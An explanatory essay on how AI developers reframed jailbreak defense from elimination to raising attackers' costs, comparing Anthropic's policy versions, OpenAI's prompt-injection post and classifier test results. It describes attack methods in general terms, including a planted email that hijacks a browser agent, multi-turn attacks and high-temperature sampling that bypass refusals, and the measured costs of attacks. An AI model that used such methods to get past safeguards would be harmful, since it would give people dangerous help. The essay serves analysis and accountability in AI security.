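# From eliminating jailbreaks to raising attackers' costs: how AI developers changed their goal, and how to score the predictions

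## What a jailbreak is, and what eliminating jailbreaks would mean

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and gets help the model should refuse to give. Most of the models discussed here are chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer requests in ordinary language and can also write code and operate other software. Developers want these models to refuse a small share of requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or malicious software, but users keep finding wordings that get them this help.

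Some people hoped that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful help, as Davies (2025) recalled in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his work attacking models for the UK AI Security Institute. Others expected developers to fix all the weaknesses. Developers now more often promise layers of safeguards that make a jailbreak hard to find and limit what an attacker gains from it. To judge that change, we need to know what "eliminating jailbreaks" would have meant, and the phrase could mean at least four different things.

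### How a chat model comes to refuse

Suppose a publisher of detective novels puts a chat model on its website. Readers may ask about plots, authors and settings, but the publisher never wants the model to name a murderer.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual next steps in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of ideal answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In safety training, the ideal and preferred answers include refusals of certain requests, so the model learns to refuse them. This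 reduces harmful answers without necessarily removing the model's ability to give them, and NIST notes that attackers can try to re-enable what the training suppressed.

Developers then put other safeguards around the model. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. In a July 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic listed classifiers alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. "Safeguards" covers all of these, as well as bans on abusive users. Defense in depth means layering several safeguards so that one failure does not let an attack through. For example, the publisher might train its model to decline questions about the culprit, and add a classifier that blocks any answer that reveals who it is.

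Safety training makes a model likely to refuse in some circumstances, but it doesn't add a fixed rule, like the line of code in a conventional program that denies entry whenever the password is wrong. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A refusal is a sequence of tokens produced this way. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

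Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much random sampling affects whether a model refuses. He gave 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak added, to four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Each model answered each request 20 times, across four temperatures from 0 to 1. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) changed between runs. Some of those changes were errors by the AI model that graded the answers. The changes were also concentrated in requests where it is unclear what a model should refuse. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same verdict; 89 percent of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the requests about self-harm were. His models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over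 to the largest commercial models, but they do show that a model can refuse one request almost every time and another only about half the time.

A later paper, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), found that this tendency exists inside the model before it writes the first word of its answer. In all seven models the paper covers, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the most likely answer would be a refusal. Random sampling can still disrupt the tendency. When one model was run at a temperature of 2, twice Larsen's highest setting, on requests it would otherwise have refused, 43 percent of its answers departed from the expected opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began like a known refusal.

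Whether a jailbreak works depends on its wording as well as on chance. Developers train a model both to be helpful and to refuse some requests. A November 2026 explainer in Business Standard described jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between those two aims, since safety training may not cover every way of framing a request. Classifiers have the same weakness because they also learn from examples. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, and it calls this band a safety margin. A wider margin stops more of the dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which is called overrefusal.

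### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attacker's work

A reader has jailbroken the publisher's model if she finds a way of asking that makes it name a murderer. She does this only by typing text, without breaking into a server or stealing a password.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants help that the safeguards should block. The user may be innocent in a prompt injection, where the attack is in text that the model reads for them, such as a web page with hidden instructions.

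People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, has complained. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins its developer's trusted instructions to text from an untrusted source. Developers use the terms less strictly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on a system of safety classifiers, lists prompt injection among the successful jailbreaking strategies in a public test. The overlap has a technical basis, since NIST traces many weaknesses of these applications to models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. But a developer that calls prompt injection incurable isn't necessarily saying the same of jailbreaks.

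A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain. The reader's way of asking is a universal jailbreak if it reveals the murderer in nearly every novel in the catalogue, rather than in just one. Davies's team concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with a model, so an attacker needs more than one successful answer.

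Testers define a universal jailbreak differently. Anthropic required a single jailbreak to produce detailed answers to all of its test questions, ten in one trial and eight in another. The research nonprofit FAR.AI counted any attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to its announcement of a model ranking, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). A technique that unlocked eight questions out of ten would therefore be universal under FAR.AI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

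The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden help. If readers make 100 attempts to learn the culprit and four succeed, the rate is 4 percent. Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the rate on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Such a rate applies only to the attacks tested, and it is not the chance that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.044)¹⁵, or about 49 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it explains why the testing company Gray Swan measures how often prompt injections succeed "within 15 attacks", as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports. Business Standard's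 *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that tests with single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, where a conversation develops over many turns.

An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack in response to it. A reader is adaptive if she works out which answers the publisher's classifier withholds and adjusts her next question, but not if she just pastes in last year's trick from a forum. A defense can do very well against a fixed list of old prompts but badly against an adaptive attacker. Davies said that each time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks.

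Attacker cost is the time, money and skill an attacker needs to get the help, plus the risk of being caught. It is higher for a reader who spends a weekend and loses two accounts to bans than for one who succeeds with her first question. Davies measures cost in working time. His team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. FAR.AI measures it in dollars, and put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at roughly $58. Whether a cost deters anyone depends on the alternatives. Few people will spend a weekend on the publisher's model when they can turn to the last page of the book in a shop. Uplift is what the model adds beyond the tools and information an attacker already has.

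### Four things that "solved" could mean

Taken literally, eliminating jailbreaks means that no prompt, in any language or of any length, ever gets the model to give forbidden help. One successful prompt would disprove a claim to have achieved this, and no amount of testing could prove it, because tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that, to its knowledge, "there are still no fully robust deep-learning models in production". The model must also remain useful, since one that refused everything would meet the literal definition. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks, 183 people found no universal jailbreak for an early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

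A developer might instead mean that nobody knows of a universal jailbreak. Whether that is true depends as much on the search so far as on the model, and it can change overnight. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version of its classifiers for a week. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. On the last two days four participants did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The claim that no universal jailbreak was known had become false by the seventh day, although Anthropic had not changed the classifiers during the week. When FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was careful to report the result as a cost above $14,200 for attacks built only from publicly documented techniques.

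"Solved" could also mean that ordinary users, who have no special skill and give up after trying a few wordings, cannot find a jailbreak. This standard is easier to meet than resistance to determined attack. On the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry consortium, all 39 models tested scored worse under attack than in their ordinary safety ratings.

The publisher's model shows how much these standards can differ. Suppose that each new wording has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the murderer's name, and that attempts are independent. If a thousand readers try 20 wordings each, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2 percent, so the publisher can fairly say that ordinary readers cannot jailbreak its model. A specialist who writes a program that makes three million attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The same model therefore passes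 the test of ordinary users but fails the test that no prompt ever works. If the specialist posts a wording that works reliably, the model will soon fail the easier test too, because ordinary readers can copy her wording.

Finally, a developer may claim that jailbreaks no longer lead to serious harm. This can be true even of a model with many known jailbreaks, if they give attackers little uplift or other safeguards catch the attacker in time. Business Standard reports that Microsoft wants people to judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone. Anthropic's July 2026 post uses a similar idea in a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The Frontier Model Forum,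 an industry body, published a scheme with four similar measures in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum advised against relying on the scheme until the Forum had considered comments.

A jailbreak's severity on such scales can fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable, since an attacker gains nothing from what anyone can already get, but it means a developer could report fewer serious jailbreaks without having improved its safeguards. Severity ratings are also open to dispute. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure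 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave and co-authors report that developers listen to researchers who bring them jailbreaks but contest how severe the findings are.

A model that no prompt could ever jailbreak would also meet the other three standards. Otherwise, meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another. A narrow technique that works only once could still expose a critical flaw in widely used software, and Anthropic's scale lets assessors raise the rating for such a case. Conversely, a universal jailbreak that only made models reveal the endings of detective novels would hurt nobody.

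All four claims also need to specify the kind of request they cover. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so jailbreaks may be "solved" for one kind of request but not for another. Once the kind of request is specified, the dispute over the change of goal comes down to three questions: which of the four did people predict, which do developers now pursue, and is the difference a correction or an evasion?

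## How developers restated their goal, 2022 to 2026

No major AI developer appears to have promised a model that nobody could jailbreak. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still existed and recommended monitoring for abuse alongside the model's training. Predictions that jailbreaks would vanish therefore went beyond what OpenAI had promised.

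This weakens the charge that developers lowered their standards but doesn't settle it, because a developer can lower even a standard that never required perfection. The best place to check is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic keeps a public log of every version since 2023, so anyone can compare the wording. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar policies. All three call for stronger safeguards once a model has particular dangerous capabilities.

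The relevant features of each text are what an attacker must achieve for the safeguards to count as failed, which harms the standard covers, how the company measures success, and whether it judges the model alone or together with its other safeguards.

### 2023: experts must fail to get catastrophic help

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which meant that the model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like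 thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would ask world-class experts to attack it with the help of skilled prompt writers. The experts had to "fail to elicit information" that was accurate, detailed and frequent enough to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. The subjects had to include cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic also considered controlled experiments in which people as skilled as real attackers would work with or without the model, to measure the difference.

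Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic described this as a commitment not to deploy such models until red-teaming "finds no risk of catastrophe". When it announced the policy, it ruled out release if expert attackers could show "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk". This is the strictest language in any version of the policy, so it is the starting point for any argument that Anthropic later retreated.

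Even so, the standard covered only jailbreaks that could enable catastrophe. If an expert got the model to write abuse or reveal one isolated fact about a toxin, that would not have counted as a failure. Anthropic also assumed from the start that some jailbreaks would get through. It wanted to add classifiers to refusal training as "defense in depth", and it promised to fix any newly discovered jailbreak that enabled catastrophic harm. It suggested a deadline of half the time in which the harm could realistically occur.

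The experts were to attack the model with its refusal training and misuse detection in place, so the policy's test covered the whole system. Anthropic noted that a model might never pass if outsiders could download its parameters or freely retrain it, because they could probably remove the safeguards.

### 2024: from expert failure to unlikely success

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect that October. Anthropic said in its changelog that it had made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more. The new deployment standard appears in full in version 2.2 (2025), and Anthropic logged no changes to it between the two versions.

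The standard requires Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. To show this, the company must map the likely threats, layer its defenses, test them by red-teaming, fix jailbreaks quickly and monitor the system in use. It must also set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted model, and show that the same protections hold when a partner company runs the model.

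In red-teaming, testers now have to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" are "highly unlikely" to consistently get help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, relative to other available tools. Under the 2023 requirement, testers had to show that world-class experts fail.

The publisher of detective novels could make the same change. Under the old test, the cleverest readers it could hire would have to fail to get a useful list of murderers. Under the new one, the publisher would check whether the readers likely to try could reliably get murderers' names, and whether they would learn much more than the reviews already reveal.

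There is a good argument for the new wording. Testing cannot rule out every attack, so a claim about likelihood is more honest, and few real attackers are world-class experts. But the new test is also easier to pass. If one expert had obtained seriously dangerous help in 2023, Anthropic would have had to count the test as failed. From 2024, it could argue that the expert was unusually skilled or that the attack did not work consistently.

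Outsiders also lost a way to check the result. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to specify the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or the criteria for passing, because these would depend on how well it could monitor the model and how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks. The 2023 policy had at least set a minimum of many dozens of hours for each subject.

The range of harms also narrowed. In version 2.2, the deployment standard applies once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a separate list of capabilities it would keep assessing, because it did not yet know where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require.

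In October 2024 Anthropic also published a non-binding, four-layer plan for meeting the standard. First, it would adjust the safeguards for different groups of users. Second, classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time. Third, slower and more thorough classifiers would check the conversations again. Fourth, Anthropic would detect jailbreaks that had succeeded and retrain its classifiers to recognize them, changing the model's instructions in the meantime if retraining took too long.

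### 2025: universal jailbreaks become the target

Anthropic's researchers stated the goal more exactly in their January 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the system of safety classifiers that the public attacked the following month. They aimed for "robustness to universal jailbreaks" related to CBRN weapons, and argued for that target in the paper.

The argument is that a person without expert training would need three things from a model to build such a weapon. The model's answers must be reliably accurate, because the person can't check scientific claims. The model must help with nearly all of the many steps involved. Its answers must also be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure. Unlike a jailbreak that works on one question, a universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, because it in effect removes the model's safeguards.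 If Anthropic can stop universal jailbreaks, it can therefore prevent most of the harm it fears without stopping every jailbreak.

An attacker can therefore get something harmful out of the model without the safeguards having failed. In Anthropic's first trial, for example, participants extracted some harmful information, but none found a universal jailbreak. The researchers also made usefulness part of the goal, so the classifiers had to run fast enough without too much compute and refuse few harmless requests.

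In the post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic conceded that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak", but claimed that the remaining ones would take "far more effort to discover".

Anthropic then had to say whether its safeguards met its own policy. It activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and explained its reasoning in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It took "robust to persistent attempts" to mean that it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone build a CBRN weapon and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It set no numerical target because it thought nobody could yet estimate the risk from real-world statistics.

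Anthropic acknowledged that others might read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that are "100% effective". It rejected these readings for two reasons. First, the policy contains rules on monitoring and on fixing jailbreaks, which would make little sense if the defenses were meant to be perfect. Second, the policy calls for a proportional approach, and Anthropic thought that the drawbacks of stricter measures would outweigh their benefits.

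It wrote that universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use" when it made the commitment, and that it had promised to make this no longer true.

The first reason is sound, and the 2023 policy supports it too. The history is harder to accept as it stands, because neither the 2023 ASL-3 deployment measures nor the later deployment standard mentions universal jailbreaks. The 2023 measures also required world-class experts to fail, which is a much stricter goal than ending easy access for almost anyone. In Anthropic's favor, the 2023 text refers to the "frequency" of dangerous answers and the later one to getting them "consistently". Both words suggest that the company worried about repeated success, and a universal jailbreak is the clearest case of that.

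How one reads the goal affects how one judges the same test result. Anthropic reported that its bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks, and its other red-teaming had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had a remedy for each. If the goal is to stop experts, each jailbreak could count as a failure until Anthropic fixed it, but if the goal is to create significant obstacles, the same jailbreaks can count as evidence of success, provided they were hard to find and quick to fix.

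The speed of fixes therefore matters a great deal under the newer reading. Anthropic expected an attacker to need help for weeks or months, and it said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. In 2023 it had suggested a limit of half the available time, and ten days is within that limit for a weapons project that takes a month. Anthropic expected fixes for more fundamental weaknesses to take weeks to months, which could be too late.

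Anthropic also acknowledged that the standard protects less well where an attacker needs only a little help, or follows a route to a weapon that the company has not focused on. It said that someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It thought this less likely than an attacker asking a long series of questions and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, so its case for targeting universal jailbreaks depends on that judgment.

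### OpenAI on prompt injection

OpenAI made the most quoted statement of the new goal in December 2025, but it was about prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI promised to keep finding and fixing weaknesses in it, and so to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation".

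To do this, OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent. The attacking model tries an attack in a simulator and uses the agent's reaction to improve it before settling on a final version. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and an email that the attacker had planted caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the new attacks and looks for weaknesses in the safeguards around it.

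The press treated the post as an admission. VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* said the risk was old and only the admission was new. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that the post's comparison of prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can fix its agent. This is a fair complaint about who should bear the loss when an attack succeeds, but it does not show that a complete fix exists.

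The post is weak evidence of a changed goal for jailbreaks, since a company could expect to do better against one kind of attack than the other. OpenAI also did not use the post to withdraw an earlier promise. It said it hoped people would come to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague", and even a careful colleague is sometimes fooled. The main weakness of the goal is that OpenAI put no figure on the cost it wanted attackers to face, so almost any improvement would count as progress and nobody could say when the cost was high enough.

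### 2026: a plan for the company and a goal for the industry

In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers began their second paper on classifiers from the premise that "no defenses are perfectly robust". They were still trying to stop universal jailbreaks for CBRN weapons, but they measured success more finely. They now counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight test questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those a model without safeguards would give. They compared systems by how many of these vulnerabilities testers found per thousand attempts and how many hours it took to find them.

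The standard became stricter in this respect. An attack that unlocked six questions out of eight would not have counted as a universal jailbreak in the public test of February 2025, but by 2026 the researchers recorded such an attack as a serious weakness. The researchers can also use a rate per thousand attempts to compare two systems, even if attackers eventually break both.

The policy itself changed more in February 2026, when Anthropic announced version 3.0 in a post explaining its thinking (Anthropic, 2026). The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

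Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" on models that could help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It also plans to continue its access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and other ASL-3 protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That argument would probably include showing that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but "cannot make guarantees", because attackers keep adapting.

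The word "sustainably" makes duration part of the standard, so a jailbreak that works well for three days until Anthropic blocks it might not count. The company's own plan also bases its minimum on past classifiers, so testers could in principle compare new ones with them. But a classifier that is as robust as it was in 2025 may give less protection later, when attackers have had more practice and the model it protects is more capable. For models that can help create weapons far worse than past ones, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard, under which even well-funded teams of experts should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably.

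Anthropic also changed what it would do if competitors were less careful. In 2023 it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. By 2025 it had added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a comparably capable model without equivalent protection. In 2026 it said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

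By July 2026 cybersecurity had returned to the discussion, and Anthropic was also grading jailbreaks for cyberattacks on its draft severity scale. Anthropic's May 2025 report had measured harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023, so a jailbreak would not become less serious just because other AI models improved. The draft scale uses the tools that exist when someone assesses the jailbreak.

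### The goals compared

| Document | What counts as failure | Harms covered | How success is measured | What is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of September 2023 | Experts get help that significantly enables a catastrophe | CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, at a minimum | Experts fail after many dozens of hours per subject | Model with its safeguards |
| Anthropic, policy of October 2024 to May 2025 | Realistic attackers consistently get help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks under assessment | Such success is "highly unlikely" | Whole system, including monitoring and repair |
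| Anthropic, classifier paper of January 2025 | A universal jailbreak | CBRN weapons | Number of test questions answered in detail | Model with classifiers |
| Anthropic, safeguards report of May 2025 | Attackers can readily make or obtain a highly effective universal jailbreak | CBRN weapons, mainly projects that need weeks or months of help | "Significant obstacles", such as more time and skill | Whole system |
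| OpenAI, Atlas post of December 2025 | A prompt injection turns the agent against its user | Any harmful action in the browser | Rising cost of attack, with no figure | Agent with its safeguards |
| Anthropic, classifier paper of January 2026 | A universal jailbreak, or one that unlocks more than five of eight questions | CBRN weapons | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts; hours needed to find them | Model with classifiers |
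| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | Attackers get past the safeguards reliably and sustainably | Chemical and biological weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as the first ones; for the industry, a strong argument | Whole system |

Anthropic judged the model together with its safeguards in every row, so it did not first promise a model that would resist attack unaided and then fall back on layers of safeguards when that failed. Its policy always aimed to prevent serious harm, and it never adopted the literal standard that no jailbreak prompt should work. In 2025 it began to treat the absence of an easily available universal jailbreak as a sign that it was succeeding.

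The measure of success changed the most. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its requirement that experts fail with a requirement that realistic attackers be unlikely to succeed, and in May 2025 it interpreted this as a requirement to create significant obstacles. It announced the first change, but described it only as a move to "more outcome-focused" requirements, so readers had to compare the two texts to see that the test had also become easier to pass. It explained the second change in detail and mentioned the stricter readings, but presented it as what the existing standard already meant.

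The definition of failure changed in the same period, from any help that significantly enabled a catastrophe to a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued openly for this change in its research paper, months before it used the same idea to show that it had complied with its policy.

Anthropic gave the least notice when it narrowed the range of harms its policy covered. By May 2025 the deployment standard no longer covered cyberattacks. The policy describes their new status, but the changelog does not list the move among the most notable changes. The February 2026 thresholds no longer include radiological or nuclear weapons. By contrast, Anthropic openly announced that it was dropping its commitment to the full set of safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, and it gave its reasons in the introduction to the new policy.

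## Three views of the change: correction, retreat, or a bar still too low

People who agree on how developers' wording changed can still disagree about whether the change was right. Some believe developers corrected a goal that never made sense, while others believe they retreated from a test they expected to fail. A third group objects to the new goal because making attacks more expensive is not enough if one successful attack could kill thousands of people. These positions overlap, and some of the best evidence for each comes from writers who favor another.

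### The case for a correction

In other kinds of security, buyers pay for delay and don't expect a barrier to hold forever, since delay is enough if a guard arrives before it runs out. Underwriters Laboratories, a US testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist particular tools, according to the retailer Safes and More. A safe earns a TL-30 rating if testers fail to open it within 30 minutes. Safe and Vault Store, another retailer, notes that the clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, and that the testers have the blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. The DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a US military guide, rates one class of cabinet at 20 hours against an intruder who wants to leave no trace, but 10 minutes against one who uses force.

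Most ciphers rest on the same reasoning. An attacker could try every key, so the designer makes the key long enough that this would take too much time. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this effort the "work factor", which a designer should compare with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone typing a guess every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all, but a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. Whether the password is secure depends on who is attacking it, and defenders of the new goal think the same is true of a chat model's safeguards.

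Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that preventing all unauthorized use is a difficult standard because proving that a system meets it requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat.

However, they warned that the work factor applies "only imperfectly" to computers. A defender can count the possible passwords, but attackers defeat most computer protections by finding a mistake in them, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. The same is true of jailbreaks. Nothing in the first five days of Anthropic's public test suggested that four successes would follow. Jailbreaking also differs from safe-cracking because anyone can copy a published jailbreak in seconds, while a burglar has to drill through each new safe. The comparison with safes is a good reason to measure the effort a jailbreak takes, but it doesn't show that the next one will take as much.

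Defenders of the change also argue that many slips do little harm, since serious misuse takes many correct answers. The AI researcher Goertzel wrote *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing* in response to the US government's demand in June 2026 that Anthropic make Claude Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak. He called "un-jailbreakable" a rhetorical notion and compared it to a house that nobody could burgle. He wants developers to make security claims about an attacker's whole campaign, because 200 prompts may together do harm that none would do alone. This test is also stricter in one respect, since a persistent attacker may succeed even if few single prompts get through.

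Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers were wrong to look for safety in the model alone. They gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening malicious pages or files. The email itself can look ordinary, and a model that writes it never sees the malicious page, so the model could be sure of refusing phishers only by refusing to write emails at all. Someone making a biological weapon would likewise ask mostly general questions about biology. They concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, in tools such as email scanners. They also saw promise in monitoring accounts, since an analyst who can read hundreds of a user's requests has much more evidence than a model judging one, and the risk of a ban or prosecution may deter some attackers.

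This is a better argument for defense in depth than for giving up on eliminating jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor described jailbreaks as "potentially fixable". They were writing about misuse that needs no jailbreak, and argued that a model nobody could jailbreak would still help phishers. They also accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), went further, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

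The essay *Is 99% Enough?* (2025), by a security researcher, makes the plainest case that the change was a correction. It argues that developers will never build a fully robust model, because the number of possible inputs is infinite and defenders are always a step behind. It concludes that developers should make attacks inaccessible to 99 percent of users, then detect the attacks that succeed and respond to them quickly, because they would never release a model if they waited until nobody could break it.

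The 99 percent figure is a guess at the share of users who lack the knowledge for the most technical attacks. Even if it is right, a service with 100 million users would still have a million with that knowledge. Attackers also don't need to invent a technique. FAR.AI (2026) reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some of its successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes.

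The evidence is stronger against the old hope that jailbreaks would fade as models became more intelligent. According to Davies, scores on capability tests account for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes the gains in resistance to investment in safeguards.

The view that the change was a correction would be weakened if someone built a useful model that withstood adaptive attackers for years, because that would show the old goal was achievable. It would also be weakened if a single answer proved enough for serious harm, or if the extra effort turned out to be trivial for the attackers who matter. For example, seven hours is a long time for a curious teenager to spend on a jailbreak, but not for someone planning a weapons project that takes months.

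### The case for a retreat

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they borrow terms from safety engineering and give them looser meanings. One of its examples is red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond, but in AI has come to mean searching a model for harmful answers and then adjusting the safeguards. The paper is about military AI, but its main argument also applies to jailbreaks.

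That argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods for analyzing the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought matched the risks people accept in daily life. Once there is a limit, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system stays within it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reverses this order by using the safety case to set the target. They argue that without a limit agreed by society, people with an interest in selling the technology decide how much risk is acceptable.

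Anthropic's record fits this description. It wrote its own policy, replaced the test in it, decided that "robust" meant putting "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way, and then judged its own safeguards by that reading. In its 2025 post on classifiers, Anthropic explained that the policy allows it to release more capable models if it can reduce the risks "to acceptable levels", and Anthropic decides what is acceptable. In July 2026 it noted that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it invited criticism of its own draft scale. That counts in its favor, although inviting criticism does not let anyone else decide.

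The comparison with safes supports the critics because an independent laboratory writes the standard. A manufacturer whose safe opens after 20 minutes can't get a 30-minute rating by arguing that 20 minutes is a significant obstacle. Saltzer and Schroeder thought designs should be open so that many reviewers could examine them and skeptical users could check for themselves that a system was adequate. Anthropic, by contrast, declined in 2024 to say in advance how many hours of testing it would require or what would count as a pass.

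A developer that chooses its own measure can choose one that makes its models look safer. Cisco, which sells security products, tested commercial models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. The attack success rate rose from about 2–4 percent with single prompts to 11–16 percent over several turns for Anthropic's Claude models, from under 3 percent to almost 25 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18 to 73 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI complained that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are good enough.

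The focus on universal jailbreaks may also make defenses look stronger than they are. Gleave and co-authors argue that narrower jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk domains, and Anthropic conceded that its standard protects less well when an attacker needs only a little help.

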